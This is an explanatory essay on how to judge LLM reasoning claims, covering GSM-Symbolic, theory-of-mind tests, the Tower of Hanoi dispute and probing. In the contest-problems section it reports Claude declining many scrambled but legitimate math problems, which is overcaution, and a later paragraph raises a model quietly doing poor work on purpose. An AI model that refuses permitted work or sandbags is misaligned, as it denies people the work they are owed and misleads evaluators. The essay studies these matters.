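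If you test many models at the usual threshold of 5 percent, about one in twenty will seem to have changed even if none did. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each model the more models they test.

### A hundred templates

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) perturbed GSM8k by turning 100 of its grade-school word problems into templates, with variables in place of the names and numbers. In one template, a woman gives her nephew some building blocks, stuffed animals and stacking rings, then buys a tube of bouncy balls. The solver must find the number of balls from the total number of toys.

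They generated 50 variants of each template, making 50 tests of 100 questions each, and tested 25 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. In other tests, they added one or two conditions to each problem, or a clause irrelevant to the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant clause |
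|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 81 | 38 | 18 |
| Gemma2-27b (instruction-tuned) | 92 | 88 | 63 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 95 | 88 | 63 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 93 | 94 | 77 |

Most models lost less than 8 points on problems with new names and numbers. For 21 of the 25 models, the original score was above the average of the 50 variant scores, often by more than one standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores typically vary. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers.

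Mirzadeh and colleagues were also struck by how much a model's score varied from one set of variants to another. For Phi-3.5-mini, the best and worst of the 50 scores were about 15 points apart. They wrote that the score of a grade-school student who really understood the math would not vary like this when only the names changed, but they did not test any students.

A spread of 15 points is about what chance would produce. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR Blogposts critique of the study's statistics, points out that any model that sometimes makes mistakes will score differently on different sets of 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82 percent, which gives a standard error of 3.8 points. Its 50 scores varied slightly less than that, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores should be about 15 points apart.

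The versions with added conditions don't meet the requirement of equal difficulty. In one original problem, the solver must find the cost of a 60-minute phone call when the price per minute falls after 10 minutes. The harder version adds another price cut after 25 minutes and a discount on bills over $10. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 82 to 45 percent on such problems, and its scores became more spread out. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the wider spread as a sign that matching patterns had become harder for the models. But chance variation grows as a score approaches 50 percent, from a standard error of 3 points at 90 percent to 5 points at 50.

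Accuracy fell faster as conditions were added. A fixed error rate per step would not produce that pattern if each condition added the same number of steps. However, Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that one condition can add more than one step. Their results show that Phi-3.5-mini handles long problems badly, but not that o1-preview does, since it scored 94 percent with two added conditions.

From all these tests, Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that current language models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. The test with new names and numbers gives little support to this hypothesis. GPT-4o's score barely changed, and Phi-3-mini still solved 81 percent of problems with combinations of numbers it had probably never seen, so it must have had some method for turning the text into a calculation. Calling that method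 pattern matching or approximate retrieval means little without a prediction of where it will fail.

### How much of the drop remains

Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that the drop was statistically significant for nearly all the models they checked. Their test treated the original score as exact and compared it with the average of the 50 variant scores. An average of 50 scores that typically vary by 3 points is uncertain by only about 0.4 points, so even a 1-point drop would count as significant. But the original score comes from only 100 questions, so for most models it is uncertain by 3 to 5 points.

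The analysis in ICLR Blogposts allowed for the uncertainty in both scores and found that only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, while one did significantly better. Mirzadeh and colleagues later added a note conceding that their results are not significant under that analysis's assumptions, without accepting the assumptions themselves. The count of three is probably too low, because the analysis treated the originals and the variants as unrelated questions. They share 100 templates, and a comparison that accounted for this would detect smaller drops.

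Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, did use the shared templates. They reran 20 of the open models on the originals and the variants. They then used a statistical model, with a separate difficulty for each template, to estimate whether the language models were less likely to solve a variant than the original. To see how much the result depended on the choice of templates, they repeated the estimate on 2,000 random redraws of the 100 templates.

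Scores changed significantly for eight of the 20 models, and all eight fell. After correction for the number of models, only the drop for Microsoft's small model phi-2, from 60 to 40 percent, remained significant.

The rerun also casts doubt on some of the original figures. In the results Mirzadeh and colleagues published, five base models have the same variant scores as their instruction-tuned versions, down to the standard deviation, which suggests a copying error. The study's largest drop (Gemma-7b, from 50 to 26 percent) and its only large gain (Llama3-8b, from 61 to 75 percent) both come from these entries. In the rerun, Gemma-7b scored 48 percent on both kinds of problem, and Llama3-8b scored 8 points lower on the variants than on the original problems.

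The variants may also be harder for the other 12 models. With only 100 original problems, a real drop of 5 points can easily fall short of significance. Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, and the average drop across all 20 was about 5 points. These are not 19 independent results, because many of the models are related and all answered the same questions, but the pattern suggests that the variants really are a little harder for these models.

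One reason may be that the variants contain larger numbers. In the original toy problem, the nephew has 62 toys, including 14 bouncy balls. The template allows only totals above 100 and at least 85 balls, so it cannot generate the original problem. ICLR Blogposts measured how well two models added numbers of different sizes, and estimated from this that the larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on this problem by 4.5 points even if the model set up every calculation correctly. The estimated drop for Llama3-8b-instruct was less than 1 point.

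Długosz and colleagues found that the variants overall had larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. When Długosz and colleagues allowed for the larger numbers, four of the eight drops were no longer significant. Of the other four, only phi-2's was still significant after they corrected for multiple tests.

They then asked the eight models to write a short Python program for each problem and had a computer run it. In this format, phi-2 scored 63 percent on the originals and 67 percent on the variants, so its 20-point drop disappeared. The simplest explanation is that phi-2 could set up the new problems but made mistakes in the arithmetic. But the worked examples in the prompt also looked different, so the new format may have helped in other ways.

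Two of the eight models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, did worse on the variants only with the original style of prompt, and number size didn't account for their drops. The only explanation Długosz and colleagues could find was patterns learned from the training data. Models in the Mistral family, which includes Mathstral, also showed gaps between their scores on GSM8k and on GSM1k, its newly written counterpart. Memory may therefore have raised some models' scores on the original problems by several points, but this is far from showing that the models can't reason.

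The rerun covers only models from the original study with 27 billion parameters or fewer, so it provides little evidence about today's best systems. It also leaves out the test with irrelevant clauses, which produced by far the largest drops.

### The five small kiwis

In one problem from that test, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

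Every model did worse on problems like this. Phi-3-mini lost more than 65 percentage points compared with GSM8k, and o1-preview lost nearly 20. These drops are too large to be luck, and ICLR Blogposts found that all 25 were significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues also showed models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause. This made little difference to some models, but a few that were weaker on ordinary problems improved a lot.

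The clauses may not have been irrelevant, since a reader may reasonably assume that the questioner mentioned the small kiwis for a reason. *GSM-Symbolic* came without the data for this test, and *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to recreate the data. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable clauses, and GPT-5.5 judged whether each one could affect the answer.

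GPT-5.5 accepted only 117 clauses as irrelevant. One rejected clause stated that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers." A model that adjusted the player's total would be reasoning well, but its answer would count as wrong under the answer key.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a drop close to the original one with all 945 clauses. With the 117 accepted clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no drop. The GPT-4o version was the one available when *GSM-Symbolic* appeared, so newer and better models can't fully explain the difference. A sample of 117 questions is enough to rule out a drop of 30 points, but not one of a few points.

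The filtering may have made the test too easy. It kept only clauses that a language model had correctly labeled irrelevant, and those may be the ones that language models can easily ignore. The judges also disagreed, with a second check by Claude Opus accepting about 36 percent of the clauses instead of 12, though the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. Human judges and solvers would provide a better check.

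Ambiguity also doesn't explain every mistake in the original test. One problem is to work out what Liam should pay "now" for school supplies. It gives the current prices and mentions that prices were 10 percent lower last year. o1-preview reduced the current prices by 10 percent and answered $261.90 instead of $291, which is wrong on any sensible reading of the question.

Golsefid added irrelevant sentences to the same 100 original problems and found large differences between models. GPT-4o-mini fell from 89 percent to 68 on a score that gives more weight to heavily altered problems. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed within about 2 points of their original scores, at 97 and 95 percent. Distraction is therefore a weakness of some models, but the results don't support claiming it for all of them.

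Other tests in the same study measured different skills. o4-mini's overall accuracy fell from 98 to 65 percent at the highest level of difficulty, which included questions with impossible premises. The right response to those questions was to object. The three models from OpenAI and Google did so only 7 or 8 percent of the time, while the much smaller phi4-mini did so 47 percent of the time. Failing to notice an impossible premise is a serious fault in a model people rely on, but it doesn't show that the model can't solve problems that make sense.

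### Contest problems in disguise

Grade-school problems are now too easy to reveal much about strong models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) used problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult contest for American high-school students. It kept the numbers, logic and answers, and changed only how the text was presented.

The problems were changed in 13 ways. Some changes reversed the order of the words or the letters within each word. Others mixed two problems word by word, or wrote the text back and forth across a grid. For nearly every change, the prompt included the rule and an instruction to recover the original problem before solving it. A program confirmed that each change could be undone exactly.

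GPT-5.4 lost only 3 percent of its accuracy on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 percent. Several open models lost far more, including Nemotron-7B (53 percent) and Qwen3-30B (47 percent). On some of the changes, Qwen3-30B solved no problems. Golikov and colleagues concluded that the open models' reasoning depends too heavily on text in its usual form.

This conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because recovering the text is a separate task. Golikov and colleagues call it trivial for a person with pen and paper, but they report no test of people. It is also an unusual kind of reading for a language model, since models process text in chunks rather than single letters.

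On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99 percent when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but only 65 percent when the same text ran up and down the columns. The mathematics was identical, so the difference must come from recovering the text, or from the effect of that work on solving the problem. An evaluator could distinguish the two by having the model write out the recovered problem and scoring that separately from the answer.

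In another experiment, Golikov and colleagues avoided the decoding problem by giving the models several ordinary contest problems in one prompt and scoring only the last one. Every open model they tested became less accurate on the last problem as the number of earlier ones grew. This is better evidence of fragility because the problem itself did not change, but it tests whether a model can stay accurate after a long stretch of unrelated text.

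GPT-5.4's success shows that it can follow the decoding rules and then answer the problems correctly. But these contest problems have been public since 2024 and 2025, so it could have produced memorized answers once it recovered the original wording. Ruling that out would require new problems.

The most misleading figure is Claude Opus 4.6's average loss of 52 percent, about the same as Nemotron-7B's. Golikov and colleagues looked at the responses and found that Claude had mostly declined to answer, especially when the prompt involved rearranged symbols. They suspect that its safety training led it to wrongly treat the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules, but they did not test this.

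A model that declines half the problems and solves the rest gets the same score as one that attempts them all and gets half wrong. The two are equally unreliable for a customer who needs answers, but they provide very different evidence about mathematical ability, because a declined problem gives almost no information about whether the model could have solved it.

Leaving out the declined problems would be only a partial solution, since a model might decline the ones it is most likely to get wrong. The clearest report gives the number of problems the model solved, the number it got wrong and the number it declined. The evaluator can then reword the instructions so that the model attempts the declined problems, and test it again.

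### Stories about what other people believe

Perturbation is also useful for testing abilities less clear-cut than arithmetic, such as theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want or intend. Psychologists often test theory of mind with a story in which a character has a false belief. For example, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn labeled "chocolate." Sam reads the label but can't see inside. A child who understands false beliefs will say that Sam expects chocolate.

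In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved about nine in ten such problems. Another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, replied the same month with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. Ullman changed small details in two standard stories so that the right answer was reversed. In one version the bag was transparent, and in another Sam had filled it with popcorn herself, but GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam believed the bag held chocolate.

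As with the surgeon riddle, the wrong answer is informative because it is the right answer to the familiar story. The transparent bag alone would be weaker evidence, since a model might understand beliefs but fail to infer that Sam can see the popcorn through the bag. That can't explain a wrong answer when Sam packed the bag herself, because she knows what is inside without having to see through it.

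Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score. This is reasonable when the average comes from stories that follow the same pattern, but a handful of altered stories can't show how often a model fails. Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested more models and more kinds of task in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023). The models had some success, but it was uneven and often disappeared when the researchers altered the stories. They concluded that the models relied on shallow rules.

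Kosinski responded with a stricter test in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024). Each of the test's 40 tasks had eight versions, including matched stories in which the character's belief was true. A model got credit for a task only if it answered all eight correctly. The version of GPT-3.5 behind the original claim now solved 20 percent of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75 percent, about as many as six-year-old children in earlier studies.

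The stricter scoring makes these figures lower than the models' accuracy on single stories. If a model's mistakes were independent, it could answer 82 percent of the stories correctly and still complete only 20 percent of the tasks. But the matched stories make a high score much harder to explain by a rule such as "people believe the label," because that rule fails whenever the character knows what is in the bag.

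*Explore Theory of Mind*, presented in 2025 by Melanie Sclar and colleagues, describes a program that builds stories and searches for those that are difficult for a model. GPT-4o's accuracy fell as low as 9 percent on them. Because the search selected difficult stories, this figure is not an estimate of how often GPT-4o misjudges beliefs. Sclar and colleagues also found that models often lost track of where people and objects were. A model that fails to track who left the room can give a wrong answer about that person's beliefs even if it understands how beliefs work.

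In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Ullman trace much of the disagreement to an unclear claim. Some researchers ask whether a model gives the answers people give, and others ask whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. Altered stories test the first question well. They can help with the second by ruling out simple rules, but they can't identify the computation, because models using quite different ones could pass every version.

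All these scores come from models released by 2024, and newer models may have learned the altered stories, which have been public for years. To test a newer model fairly, an evaluator should write pairs of unfamiliar stories that differ only in one detail, which makes the character's belief true in one story and false in the other, and test people on them too. Asking separately what each character saw would show whether a wrong answer came from misjudging the belief or from losing track of the events.

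## Check whether a failure has another cause

If a model misjudges a character's beliefs because it lost track of the events, an evaluator who sees only the wrong answer may conclude that the model can't reason about beliefs. Millière and Rathkopf call this mistake auxiliary oversight, the assumption that failing a test of an ability always means lacking it. In examples they borrow from psychology, an animal that ignores a mark on its own face in a mirror may recognize itself but have no interest in the mark, and a student who can't solve a problem in her head may solve it right away with pen and paper.

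Millière and Rathkopf sort the auxiliary factors in language models into extra demands in the task, limits on computation, and interference between mechanisms.

### Extra demands in the task

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model is sensitive to subject-verb agreement. One method is to show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is the better English sentence, 1 or 2. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so the evaluator can also check, without asking a question, whether the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

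In 2024, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared the two methods and found that the probabilities gave different, and often better, results than the questions across models of several sizes. To answer the question, a model must judge language explicitly and report its judgment as a number, which is a separate skill from following the grammar. Millière and Rathkopf consider this a genuine demand because it lowers performance, and an auxiliary one because tracking grammar doesn't involve such judgments.

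Tests that compare probabilities also need controls. A model might give "has" a higher probability than "have" just because "has" is common after "child." Adding pairs in which "have" is correct would reveal this.

In a more famous case, from 2024, people shared many examples of leading models miscounting the r's in "strawberry" as two. A model receives the word as one or a few tokens instead of the ten letters a person sees, so counting the r's also requires having learned how each token is spelled.

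An evaluator can remove the need to know a word's spelling by putting spaces between its letters, which usually makes each letter a separate token. If the model now finds three r's in "strawberry", it can count, and the spelling was the obstacle. If it still finds two, it is either miscounting or repeating a remembered answer. The test should use unfamiliar words, because the right answer for "strawberry" is now widely available online.

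Whether spelling is auxiliary depends on the claim. It is auxiliary if the claim is that a model can count to three. If the claim is that the model can help with crosswords, spelling is part of the ability, so the original failure counts fully against the claim.

### Limits on computation and interference

A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. Many step-by-step problems need more than that, so the model cannot solve them if it has to answer immediately. Writing a chain of thought gives it more computation. The same model can therefore fail a problem with a small token budget and solve it with a larger one.

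Millière and Rathkopf illustrate this with Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation many times before it produces a word. In one test sentence, someone makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because the *blank* are too big. The model favored "jars" after a few repetitions but switched to "glow sticks," the correct answer, after more. The question and the trained network were the same both times, so missing knowledge can't explain the first answer.

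Interference is harder to spot. In 2022, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The network learned a general method for adding while it still held memorized answers to its training problems, and those answers hurt its performance on new problems until further training removed them. An evaluator who saw only the test scores before then would have concluded that the network had done nothing but memorize.

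### The Tower of Hanoi

The longest public argument over whether a model's failure had another cause concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the whole stack to another peg, moving only the top disk of a stack each time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

With N disks, the solver has to move the smaller N − 1 onto the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the others back on top of it. Each added disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 disks, 255 for 8 and 1,023 for 10.

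In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used this puzzle and three others to test reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The models had to write out every move without running any code, and a simulator checked each move. The team analyzed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size and allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens.

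Claude was nearly perfect with 5 disks. According to Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, it was right less than 80 percent of the time with 7 and almost never with 8. The other reasoning models collapsed at similar sizes. Two further results suggested that the length of the task wasn't the only cause. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model collapsed, its chain of thought got shorter, although it had plenty of room left. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, it still collapsed at about the same size.

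Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities" for planning tasks. An article in Communications of the ACM added that a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn the puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi. But a child moves real disks and can see where they are. The fair comparison would be with people who have to write 255 moves without looking at a board, and Shojaee and colleagues didn't test any.

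### The reply that was a joke

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) was the most widely shared reply, and Claude Opus wrote most of it. The paper attributed the collapse to the design of the test and made three main objections.

One proposed explanation was that the solutions were too long to write out. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. The limit can't explain a collapse at 8 disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggested that models had deliberately cut their answers short, as one did "to avoid making this too long."

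The position of the errors counts against that suggestion. If a model merely stops early, the moves it has listed are still correct. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues reported that the first illegal or impossible move typically came around move 40 of 255 with 8 disks, and within the first 100 of 1,023 moves with 10 disks. They also dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks, for which the objection about length was valid.

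Another objection was that the models could solve the puzzle if allowed to express the solution compactly. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. They wrote it with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics. Lawrence Chan of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, made a similar argument in earnest. According to The Decoder, Chan asked why anyone should judge a language model without the code interpreter that ordinary chatbots have.

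Shojaee and colleagues answered that a teacher who asks for an integral by hand already knows the result and wants to see whether the student understands. This is a fair defense of banning tools, but it doesn't settle what the failure means. A correct program shows that a model can state the method. It is weak evidence that the model could have found the method, since many textbooks include programs for this puzzle, and it doesn't show that the model can carry out 255 steps without a mistake. "Can solve the Tower of Hanoi" can mean any of these three abilities, and much of the argument came from people defending one and disputing another.

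The third objection was correct. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, but Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had counted the models' answers as failures. They left those cases out of the revised paper. They also note that the models were already failing with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 crossings.

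Lawsen later described the reply as a joke filled with errors, according to The Decoder. In a post that Kellogg (2025) quotes, Lawsen wrote that what had been "intended as obvious satire" turned out to be hard to tell from work that people submit seriously. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, took the episode as a sign that the other side had no real answer, and judged the Apple paper basically correct. But whether six pairs can cross in a boat for three doesn't depend on what Lawsen intended. Each objection needs its own check, and other researchers soon ran several.

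### Removing the suspected causes

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objection about length by having Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the puzzle in stages. Each prompt gave the current position and asked for only the next few moves. They ran 10 trials for each size from 3 to 10 disks. The model still failed consistently with about 8 disks or more, so output length was not the main obstacle.

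They also reran River Crossing with solvable puzzles only. Gemini reliably solved it with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves, but had great trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. The five-pair puzzle takes far fewer moves but has very few solutions. Length alone therefore didn't prevent Gemini from solving a puzzle, and the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty.

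Another possible cause is that a model has to remember where all the disks are. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) removed this burden in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time in a simulated puzzle that blocked illegal moves and showed the new position. The collapse came earlier than before. The models often returned to positions they had already visited and repeated the same moves from there.

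This is weak evidence against the memory explanation. Su and colleagues ran each condition once and used the versions of the models without extended reasoning. Starting from a position in the middle also adds a difficulty, because the solver has to work out the next move rather than follow the rhythm of writing the whole solution in one go. Solving in stages has the same drawback, so neither experiment removed one cause without changing anything else.

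Shojaee and colleagues themselves tested whether randomness caused the collapse. Models normally pick each token partly at random, and one unlucky pick could spoil a long solution. But DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at 8 disks with the randomness turned off, whereas with it on, the model solved 18 percent of the 8-disk puzzles and collapsed at 9. Random picks therefore didn't cause the collapse, though the most probable token can still be the wrong one.

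### Small errors over many moves

Extra moves lower the score just as extra steps do in a word problem. If every move is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the chance of a flawless solution is *p* multiplied by itself once for each move. For 10 disks and 99.9 percent accuracy:

0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36

| Disks | Moves | Flawless at 99% per move | Flawless at 99.9% | Flawless at 99.99% |
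|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 0 | about 0 | 4% |

A model can therefore get 99 moves out of 100 right and still score near zero on 10 disks. Few people would say that a person with that accuracy doesn't understand the puzzle.

But independent errors don't explain why the collapse is so sudden. A model that solves 80 percent of 7-disk puzzles gets each move right about 99.8 percent of the time. At that rate it should solve 64 percent of 8-disk puzzles, but Claude solved almost none. Claude also sometimes got past move 100 with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12, which we wouldn't expect if the error rate were constant.

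Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that the formula for independent errors fits poorly, and they proposed another. A transformer's attention mechanism determines how much weight each earlier token gets. They assume that it is slightly off, and that these errors build up together when a text repeats a few symbols many times. The typical error then grows in proportion to the length of the task, and the model produces a wrong token once the error crosses a threshold. With two possible directions of error, their formula reduces to

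accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

where *c* is the length of the task and *r* is a noise rate that depends on the model and the prompt. If such a model solves 80 percent of tasks with 127 moves, it solves 33 percent of those with 255. That is a much steeper fall than 64 percent, though still not as steep as Claude's. Extra disks may also make each move harder, which this calculation leaves out.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. For the Tower of Hanoi, they always used 10 disks, labeled them in random order so that memorized solutions wouldn't work, and asked for only the first part of the solution. The prompt also gave a simple rule for choosing which disk to move. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the formula fitted the results well. Since the models didn't have to reason to find the solution,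 Raju and Netrapalli concluded that the cause was a build-up of small errors.

Shojaee and colleagues had also seen performance collapse when the method was supplied, and read it as a limit on following logical steps. The two teams disagree partly about whether careful execution counts as reasoning, a question that fitting a curve can't settle. A good fit is only moderate evidence for a cause, because other explanations could produce a similar curve. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until the prompt forced the model to use one fixed method.

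A better test is to reduce the supposed cause and see whether accuracy rises. Raju and Netrapalli did this for multiplication by having Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each number as a polynomial, which labelled each digit with its place and made it harder to confuse with the others. Flash then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. The new prompt also changed the method of multiplying, but the gain shows that Flash could multiply more accurately than its earlier errors suggested.

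For the Tower of Hanoi, the closest equivalent is to keep each piece of work short and correct errors along the way. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits the puzzle into single moves, collects several answers for each and takes a vote. It completed more than a million steps, the length of a 20-disk solution, without an error. The model and the voting software achieved this together, but voting would not have worked if the model had usually been wrong about single moves. *LEAD* (2026) uses a format that would help locate the remaining errors. The model gets the strategy in the prompt and has to write both the move and the resulting position, so an evaluator can tell a badly chosen move from a good one carried out wrongly.

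The evidence supports only the narrow conclusion that the models of 2025 could not reliably write out Tower of Hanoi solutions for 8 or more disks. The length limit was not the reason, and accumulating errors explain much of the failure. But those errors don't easily explain why some models kept returning to earlier positions even when they were shown where the disks were. That behavior looks more like a failure to plan.

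### Where current models stand

These Tower of Hanoi results all come from models released in 2025, so they are weak evidence about the systems of December 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes how reasoning models went on to win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and then to solve open problems. A long proof fails if one essential step is wrong, so these successes are hard to explain if models generally can't reason past a modest number of steps.

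Language models still make mistakes on easy tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 current models 544 elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. When a model had to be right on every try and every variant, the average for those five fell to 86 percent.

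These models look somewhat worse here than they would in everyday use, because each group of questions started from one that at least one of five recent models had got wrong. Errors in visual perception made up 73 percent of the total. The top models scored 100 percent when one success in several attempts was enough, so their failures were mostly lapses in abilities they had. Lapses still matter to anyone who needs the right answer every time, and they are evidence against a claim of *reliable* ability.

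### Letter strings in a strange alphabet

The dispute over letter-string analogies is also about an extra demand in the task. In 2023, Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat the average person on several kinds of new analogy problem. One problem was to change *mno* the way *abc* changes to *abe*. The answer is *mnq*, because the last letter moves forward two places.

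Lewis and Mitchell replied to this result with problems that used reordered alphabets. Because the reordering hurt the models much more than it hurt people, Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues answered in 2024 that the new problems also test counting. To move two places along an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to work out each letter's position, and language models counted badly unless they could run code.

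Millière and Rathkopf accept the logic of Webb's team's argument. People also have to keep count, but they can look back at the printed alphabet, so counting may be much easier for them. This makes counting a plausible cause of the gap, but doesn't show that it was the actual cause.

The wrong answers could help show whether a solver miscounted or used the wrong alphabet. Suppose the test alphabet is the usual one with *e* and *m* swapped, and *abc* changes to *abm*. The last letter has moved two places forward in the test alphabet, so *ijk* should become *ije*. A solver who understands the analogy but miscounts might answer *ijl* or *ijn*. One who falls back on the ordinary alphabet will answer *ijm*. If most of the errors were *ijm*, miscounting would be a poor explanation for them.

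An evaluator can also remove the need to count by numbering the letters in the prompt or letting the model run code. The code should only look up positions. If it also searches for the rule that connects the strings, the model's success is evidence about a different ability, or at least a different way of exercising the same one.

### Giving people and models the same help

Sometimes the comparison with people introduces the extra demand. In 2022, Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported that people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. In "The actors that the teacher that the boys know likes are late," for example, "are" has to agree with "actors," nine words earlier.

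Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. Lampinen put a few worked examples in the models' prompts to make up for this. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had seen.

A handful of examples is unlikely to have taught the models a grammar rule this intricate, and the people had practice too. The experiment doesn't show how models and people would compare if neither had any preparation, which would also be a fair comparison.

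A model may also do less than it can. It may decline openly, as Claude did with scrambled contest problems, or it could do poor work without disclosing that it held back. In the second case, a reader could not tell from the score alone whether the model lacked the ability.

### A rule against excuses

Anyone who attributes a failure to something other than a lack of the ability has to remove that cause and test the model again. Until someone does, the explanation is only a hypothesis, and it should not restore confidence in the claimed ability.

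The retest has to meet some conditions:

1. The proposer says beforehand how much the score should rise if the cause is real.
2. The new test changes that one thing, as far as possible, and adds no new difficulty.
3. The help doesn't do the work. Spacing out the letters of a word is fair, but underlining the r's is not.
4. The evaluator gives the same help to a system that lacks the ability. If its score rises just as much, the help is supplying the answers.

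You can often use a weaker language model, or an early version of the same one, for the last check. For instance, Lampinen's worked examples should not much help a network that has never learned English grammar.

If the score recovers, the failure no longer counts against the ability, though it still matters to anyone who will use the model under the original conditions. If the score stays low after a fair retest, the defender has to give up that explanation, and the failure becomes stronger evidence against the ability. The length limit is one such failed explanation for the collapse at 8 disks.

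Critics have to accept the same procedure. If a critic attributes a failure to a missing ability and the model then succeeds when the letters are spaced out, the critic can't dismiss that success on the grounds that the spaces helped, unless the original claim was about reading ordinary text. If nobody can run the retest, perhaps because the developer has withdrawn the model, both sides should give the failure less than full weight.

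## Look at how the model reaches its answer

A table of stored sums gives the same answers as a general procedure for adding until a question falls outside the table. An evaluator can test larger numbers, but a larger table would match the procedure on those too.

The evaluator can also examine the mechanism, the steps inside the model that turn the question into the answer. A model that looks up sums in a table needs a separate entry for 36 plus 59, while a model that follows a procedure uses the same steps for that sum as for many others. Knowing which method a model uses helps predict how it will do on sums nobody has tried.

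### Reading and altering internal activity

A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises the list in dozens of successive layers. These changing numbers are the model's internal activity. Anyone with a copy of the model can record this activity and overwrite it while the model runs.

One way to read the activity is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something from the activity alone. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues did this in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) with Llama3-8B as it solved problems such as 226 − 68. From layer 16 onward, a probe could predict the answer from the activity at the equals sign.

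A probe can show that a model contains certain information, but the model may not be using it. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can even decode a whole circuit, a set of connected parts that appears to do a job, when it contributes little to what the network does. To find out whether the model uses the information or the circuit, researchers have to alter it and see whether the answer changes.

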